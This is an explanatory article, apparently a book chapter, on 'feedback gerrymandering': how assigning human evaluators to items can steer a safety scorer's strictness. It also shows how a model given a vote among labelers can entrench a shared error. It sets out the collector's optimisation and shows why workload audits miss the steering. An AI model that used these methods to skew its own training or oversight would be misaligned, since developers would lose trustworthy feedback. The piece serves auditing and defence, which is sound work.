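Contributors to Community Notes can choose which notes they rate. On a platform that pays evaluators, software or a manager may assign the items instead, and those assignments can change what a model learns even if everyone judges honestly and does the same amount of work. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tested this on recorded human judgments. The name comes from electoral gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw voting districts to change who wins.

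In their example, Alice and Bob each have time to judge one of two chatbot responses, one about health and one about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health responses unsafe and less likely to call political ones unsafe. Suppose their chances of saying "unsafe" are as follows.

| | Health response | Political response |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | 20% |
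| Bob | 20% | 80% |

If Alice judges the response about politics and Bob judges the one about health, the two responses get an average of 0.4 "unsafe" labels in total (0.2 + 0.2). If they swap, the average total is 1.6. Both people are truthful in either case, and an auditor who counted only how many judgments each person made would see no difference between the two assignments.

### How a collector chooses

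Liu and colleagues call whoever assigns people to items the collector. Their collector knows how people judged earlier items and what the new items contain, but not how anyone will judge them. For each new item, software predicts each person's judgment from how people in general judged similar items and how far this person differed from them. To make a model stricter, the collector picks the assignment that maximises

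Σ m(i, p) × ŷ(i, p)

Here m(i, p) is 1 if person i judges item p and 0 otherwise, ŷ(i, p) is the predicted judgment (from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe), and Σ is the sum over all pairs of people and items. To make the model more lenient, the collector minimises the same sum. Each person's workload and the number of judges per item stay fixed, and in some tests the number of judges from each demographic group is fixed too.

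Because workloads are fixed, the collector needs people who are strict about different subjects and gains nothing from people who are simply stricter than others. If Alice's chances of choosing "unsafe" were 80% for health and 50% for politics, and Bob's were 50% and 20%, both assignments would give an average of 1.0 "unsafe" labels.

A scorer then learns from the assigned people's real judgments to predict how people would judge new items. Like the standard reward model described earlier, it has no information about who made each judgment.

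In theory, a collector who knows everyone's opinions can reverse a majority preference by choosing who compares which options. Liu and colleagues construct a group of 27 people who each rank three options. If everyone compared every pair of options, each comparison would be decided by 15 votes to 12, and the results would form a consistent ranking. If each person compares only one pair, with nine people per pair, the collector can reverse any or all of the three results, by 6 votes to 3. Large majorities are harder to reverse. If 23 of the 27 people prefer one option to another, no choice of nine voters can produce a majority against it, because only four people disagree.

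### Steering a safety scorer

The main experiments used DICES, a collection of people's judgments about whether chatbot conversations are safe. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, as the scorer and counted how many new conversations it flagged as unsafe. They compared the steered assignments with six neutral ones, chosen by a random rule that did not use any judgments.

| Test | People | Judgments used in training | Change in share flagged | 95% interval |
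|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller data set, first split | 104 | 312 | +63.1 points | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller data set, second split | 104 | 312 | +5.0 points | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Larger data set, 144 conversations | 144 | 432 | +8.9 points | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger data set, 432 conversations | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 points | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first two rows differ greatly, although they come from the same 104 people and the steering changed the training data by similar amounts. Steering produced 137 "unsafe" judgments in the first split, compared with about 108 under the neutral assignments, and 120 in the second, compared with about 98.

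Much of the difference probably comes from the cut-off for flagging a conversation. If many scores are just below it, a small increase flags many conversations. In the second split, steering in the lenient direction lowered the average predicted chance of "unsafe" by about 10 points without changing any decisions, because the neutral models hadn't flagged anything.

The last row is weak evidence because its interval includes zero, and an earlier comparison with two other neutral assignments gave a change of −5.5 points, the opposite of what the collector wanted. Almost all of the difference between the two results came from the choice of neutral assignments. The second row is borderline, since its interval includes zero when calculated another way.

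With so few judgments per person, chance alone can greatly affect how strict a model is. In the first split, the model trained on one of the original neutral assignments flagged no conversations, while the model trained on the other flagged 31%. A developer who uses a single random assignment could therefore get a strict or a lenient model by chance. Training several models on different random assignments would reveal the problem but would take more computing.

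Steering can also make the model less accurate. In the first split, the steered scorer flagged 66% of the conversations that most people had judged safe.

### Steering in both directions

In a second data set, Road, 48 people rated how hazardous short driving videos look. Training used each person's ratings of 18 videos, with three people rating each video. An image model called ConvNeXt scored the videos. The table shows how steering changed the average score and the share of videos rated highly hazardous.

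| Direction | Average score (out of 100) | Share rated highly hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Towards higher hazard | +3.6 points | +12.5 percentage points |
| Towards lower hazard | −3.5 points | −9.5 percentage points |

All four changes were clearly different from zero. Doubling the panels to six people per video didn't remove the problem, as the average score still moved by +3.9 and −2.5 points.

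In these experiments, the researchers replayed existing judgments and revealed only the ones that a given assignment would have collected. The past and current judgments came from the same data sets. The tests therefore can't show whether people's habits would stay predictable for months, or whether evaluators would refuse some tasks or notice the pattern. Nobody used the scorers to train a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown. The results show what a collector could do, but they are not evidence that any company has done it.

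### Limiting and auditing assignments

One way to limit steering is to restrict what the collector knows. The average gap between the video models steered upward and those steered downward was 2.3 points when the software could link only 16 past ratings to each person, 4.9 points with 64 ratings, and 7.0 points with all 288. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept each person's past deviations but shuffled which videos they belonged to. However, the same information also lets a platform send database questions to people who understand databases.

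A platform can also restrict the choice of evaluators. When a rule that ignored judgments fixed half of the video assignments, the gap fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points for ConvNeXt and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another image model, ResNet50. Every person still rated the same number of videos. This is a good result for a measure that takes little effort, although these figures cover only the video task.

Requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar items worked less reliably. It cut the gap on videos from 6.5 to 5.0 points, compared with a control rule that grouped the videos differently, but it brought no clear benefit on the DICES conversations. Such quotas help only if the groups match the subjects people disagree about.

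Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record the assignment rules and what the collector knew, as well as how much each person contributed. An auditor with access to the past judgments could also calculate the collector's sum for the real assignment and for 1,000 random ones with the same workloads. If the real sum is higher than nearly all the others, chance is an unlikely explanation.

An expertise recommender can steer a model without anyone meaning it to, so that pattern wouldn't prove bad intent. A platform that sends health questions to doctors would produce the same pattern if doctors are stricter about medical advice, and it might get better judgments as a result.

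### When the model gets a vote

In the receipt-sorting system that Beskorovainyi describes, the model also influences the evaluators. Once a trained model passes a quality check, it votes alongside the people, starting with a weight of 1. Its weight, like theirs, rises by 0.1 when it agrees with the consensus and falls by 0.1 when it disagrees, up to a maximum of 2. A person can therefore gain voting weight by agreeing with a model that learned from earlier votes.

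In a hypothetical example, Ines and a colleague, Maya, have the current database manual, while Jon and Kim have the outdated one. All four have reached a weight of 2 by agreeing on easy questions. In every five AI-written answers they judge, the first three concern upgrades, which the old manual gets wrong. All four people judge the other two correctly.

Without a model, each upgrade answer ties 4 to 4, so a person decides and the weights stay the same. If that person looks up the current manual, the platform always records the right label.

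Now suppose the group adds a model that has learned the old manual's mistake from earlier labels. The vote on the first upgrade answer goes the wrong way by 5 to 4, so Jon, Kim and the model count as correct, and Ines's and Maya's votes lose weight.

| Weight of each voter | When the model joins | After 50 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon and Kim | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
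| Ines and Maya | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

After 100 answers, the platform has recorded 60 wrong labels. Without the model, all 60 would have gone to a person. Even if the platform now withdraws the model, Jon and Kim will outvote Ines and Maya by 4.0 to 0.4.

The developer then trains the next model on these labels. In Beskorovainyi's system, a retrained model has to pass a test on items kept out of its training. If the labels for that test come from the same votes, a model that repeats the mistake will score 100%, and a model that is always right will score 40% and probably fail.

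The damage depends on how common the mistake is. If only the first two of every five answers concern upgrades, the platform still mislabels those two, but Ines and Maya regain their lost weight over the other three. Withdrawing the model would then bring back the ties. The loop can also help. If the model had learned the correct method, Jon and Kim would have lost weight instead, and the platform would have needed fewer human decisions.

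### Evidence of such loops

Beskorovainyi's system is a direct example of the design because it uses the vote described above in daily operation. But the company's data are confidential, and the published simulation leaves the model out of the vote. Beskorovainyi warns that a model included in the vote could reinforce its own errors, and describes this risk as unresolved.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes a method that comes close to the full loop. It scores workers when each item has only one label. The ordinary Dawid and Skene method can't do this, because every worker agrees perfectly with the only label available, their own. The 2017 method instead trains a model on everyone's labels and treats its predictions as the correct answers. It scores each worker against these, retrains the model with the new scores, and repeats.

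This helped in their experiments, including on real crowdworkers' labels for a collection of photographs. The loop works when people's mistakes are scattered, because scattered mistakes don't teach the model any consistent wrong answer. A worker who clicks at random will then disagree with the model more often than a careful worker will.

The method assumes that a worker's chance of error depends only on the correct label, not on the particular item. Jon and Kim violate this assumption because they are wrong about one subject, and the model can learn their mistake from the content. The method also assumes that the platform assigns workers at random, which is false when a collector steers assignments.

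*CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) gives the model a vote in a single pass. The vote's weight is based on how often the model matches the majority, and is multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item. With four labels per item, a model about as reliable as a typical person therefore counts as two people.

In Goh and colleagues' method, people's voting weights depend only on how often they agree with one another, but their quality ratings also depend on the model. If two people depart from the consensus equally often, the one whose unusual answers the model gives a higher probability gets the better rating. Goh and colleagues report that their method produced better estimates than the Dawid and Skene method on real image labels. If a platform used these ratings to choose its next evaluators, the model would influence who was chosen, creating a feedback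 loop.

Evidence from language models is more indirect. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small models treat repeated reports of one observation as new evidence. After eight repetitions, models with ordinary training on the task had shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move a 50% belief to 73%. They shifted even though the prompts stated where each report came from.

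The researchers also simulated a loop in which more people passed on a model's report when the model was more confident, and the model then read those reports. Training the models to recognise repeats reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. The simulation had no real people or evaluator weights, so it supports only one step of the argument, that a model can mistake repeats of its own report for independent confirmation.

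A model's answers can also enter the data through human evaluators, even when the model has no formal vote. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that evaluators may pass their work to an AI model or be influenced by using one. If Maya took her answer from a chatbot that had learned from the old manual, the platform would count the chatbot's mistake as her independent judgment.

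None of this work measures whether people who agree with a model gain influence over several generations of models. Each step in this process is plausible or has been built, but the size of the overall effect is unknown.

### Breaking the loop

Beskorovainyi suggests two safeguards, neither of which the paper tests. The first is to keep the model's weight below the maximum that people can reach. This would help if five people each had a weight of 2, and three were right and two were wrong. A model with a weight of 2 could force a tie by siding with the two, but a model with less weight could not. The safeguard wouldn't help Ines and Maya, because a model with any weight decides the result when people are evenly split.

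The second is to let only people vote on a fixed share of items. In the example, this fails once the weights have changed. After five answers, Jon and Kim already outweigh Ines and Maya by 4.0 to 3.8, so they win even when the model doesn't vote. To prevent this, the platform would have to give everyone an equal vote on these items, which would bring back the ties and send the upgrade answers to a person again.

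The human-only items should also be chosen at random. Sending people only the items on which the model was unsure would miss the mistakes it makes confidently. But random selection can't correct a mistake most evaluators share, since a random panel will usually share it too.

Known answers from outside the loop can correct such a mistake, but only if the platform uses them well. Suppose the platform knows the right answer to a random quarter of the upgrade questions and adjusts weights on those according to the truth. It would then count Ines and Maya as correct 55% of the time, and the other three voters 85% of the time. Because both rates are above 50%, Ines's and Maya's weights would average about 1.6 and the others' nearly 2, so the wrong side would still win on all the remaining upgrade questions.

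Keeping two separate scores works better.

| | Agreement with the model | Accuracy on known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jon and Kim | 100% | 40% |
| Ines and Maya | 40% | 100% |

If a platform averaged the two columns, all four people would score 70%, which would hide the fact that the people who disagree with the model are right. If it keeps the columns separate, it can set voting weights from the second and use the first only as a warning sign. It should also test the model on the same known answers and score everyone separately by subject, since Jon and Kim are reliable on everything except upgrades.

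*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) likewise recommends using both known answers and agreement between evaluators. It also suggests trusting a model more when agreement is consistently high. This is risky in a feedback loop, where agreement can rise because dissenters have lost their influence or started using the model themselves.

Known answers are expensive, but a platform can use them to check workers' labels on other items. *Enhanced Nearest Neighbor Classification for Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that uses expert answers to predict the correct labels for each worker's items, then scores the worker against those predictions. The predictions don't use the workers' own labels, so a mistake doesn't look correct just because many workers share it. However, the method's mathematical guarantee requires much more expert data than data from any one worker.

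Outside judgments can also correct a steered model after training. Liu and colleagues used 576 separate ratings to shift the ResNet50 video model's scores, which reduced the average effect of steering from +5.3 and −3.7 points to almost nothing. But a uniform shift can't change which videos a model ranks above others. After a similar correction to ConvNeXt, steering still changed the share of videos rated highly hazardous by +5.6 and −3.8 percentage points.

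### Panels that discuss before judging

Discussion might let Ines show Jon the current manual, which would correct the source of the mistake. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested discussion in a setting meant to resemble the oversight of advanced AI. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology, and non-experts judged which claim was true. Some judges then discussed the question, either in small groups or with two AI models arguing opposite sides. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting. The table shows how often the judges were right.

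| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who discussed in groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Reading the debate helped, but discussing it afterwards added no measurable benefit. Voting produced the largest gains, partly because the voting groups started from a lower level. Voting and group discussion ended at similar levels, so the main reasons to prefer voting are that it is cheaper and keeps each person's judgment separate. All the judges were non-experts, and a panel with one member who can prove the others wrong, as Ines can, may gain more from discussion.

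AI panels did worse when their members were alike. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the minority member changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority members. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. But Carro and colleagues found that discussion improved panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges were older models, and the researchers had deliberately given some of them false beliefs, so current models may behave differently.

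If a platform lets evaluators discuss their judgments, it should first record each person's private judgment. Otherwise, when Ines gives way to Jon and Kim, the record will show all three in agreement, and the developer will not know that anyone objected.
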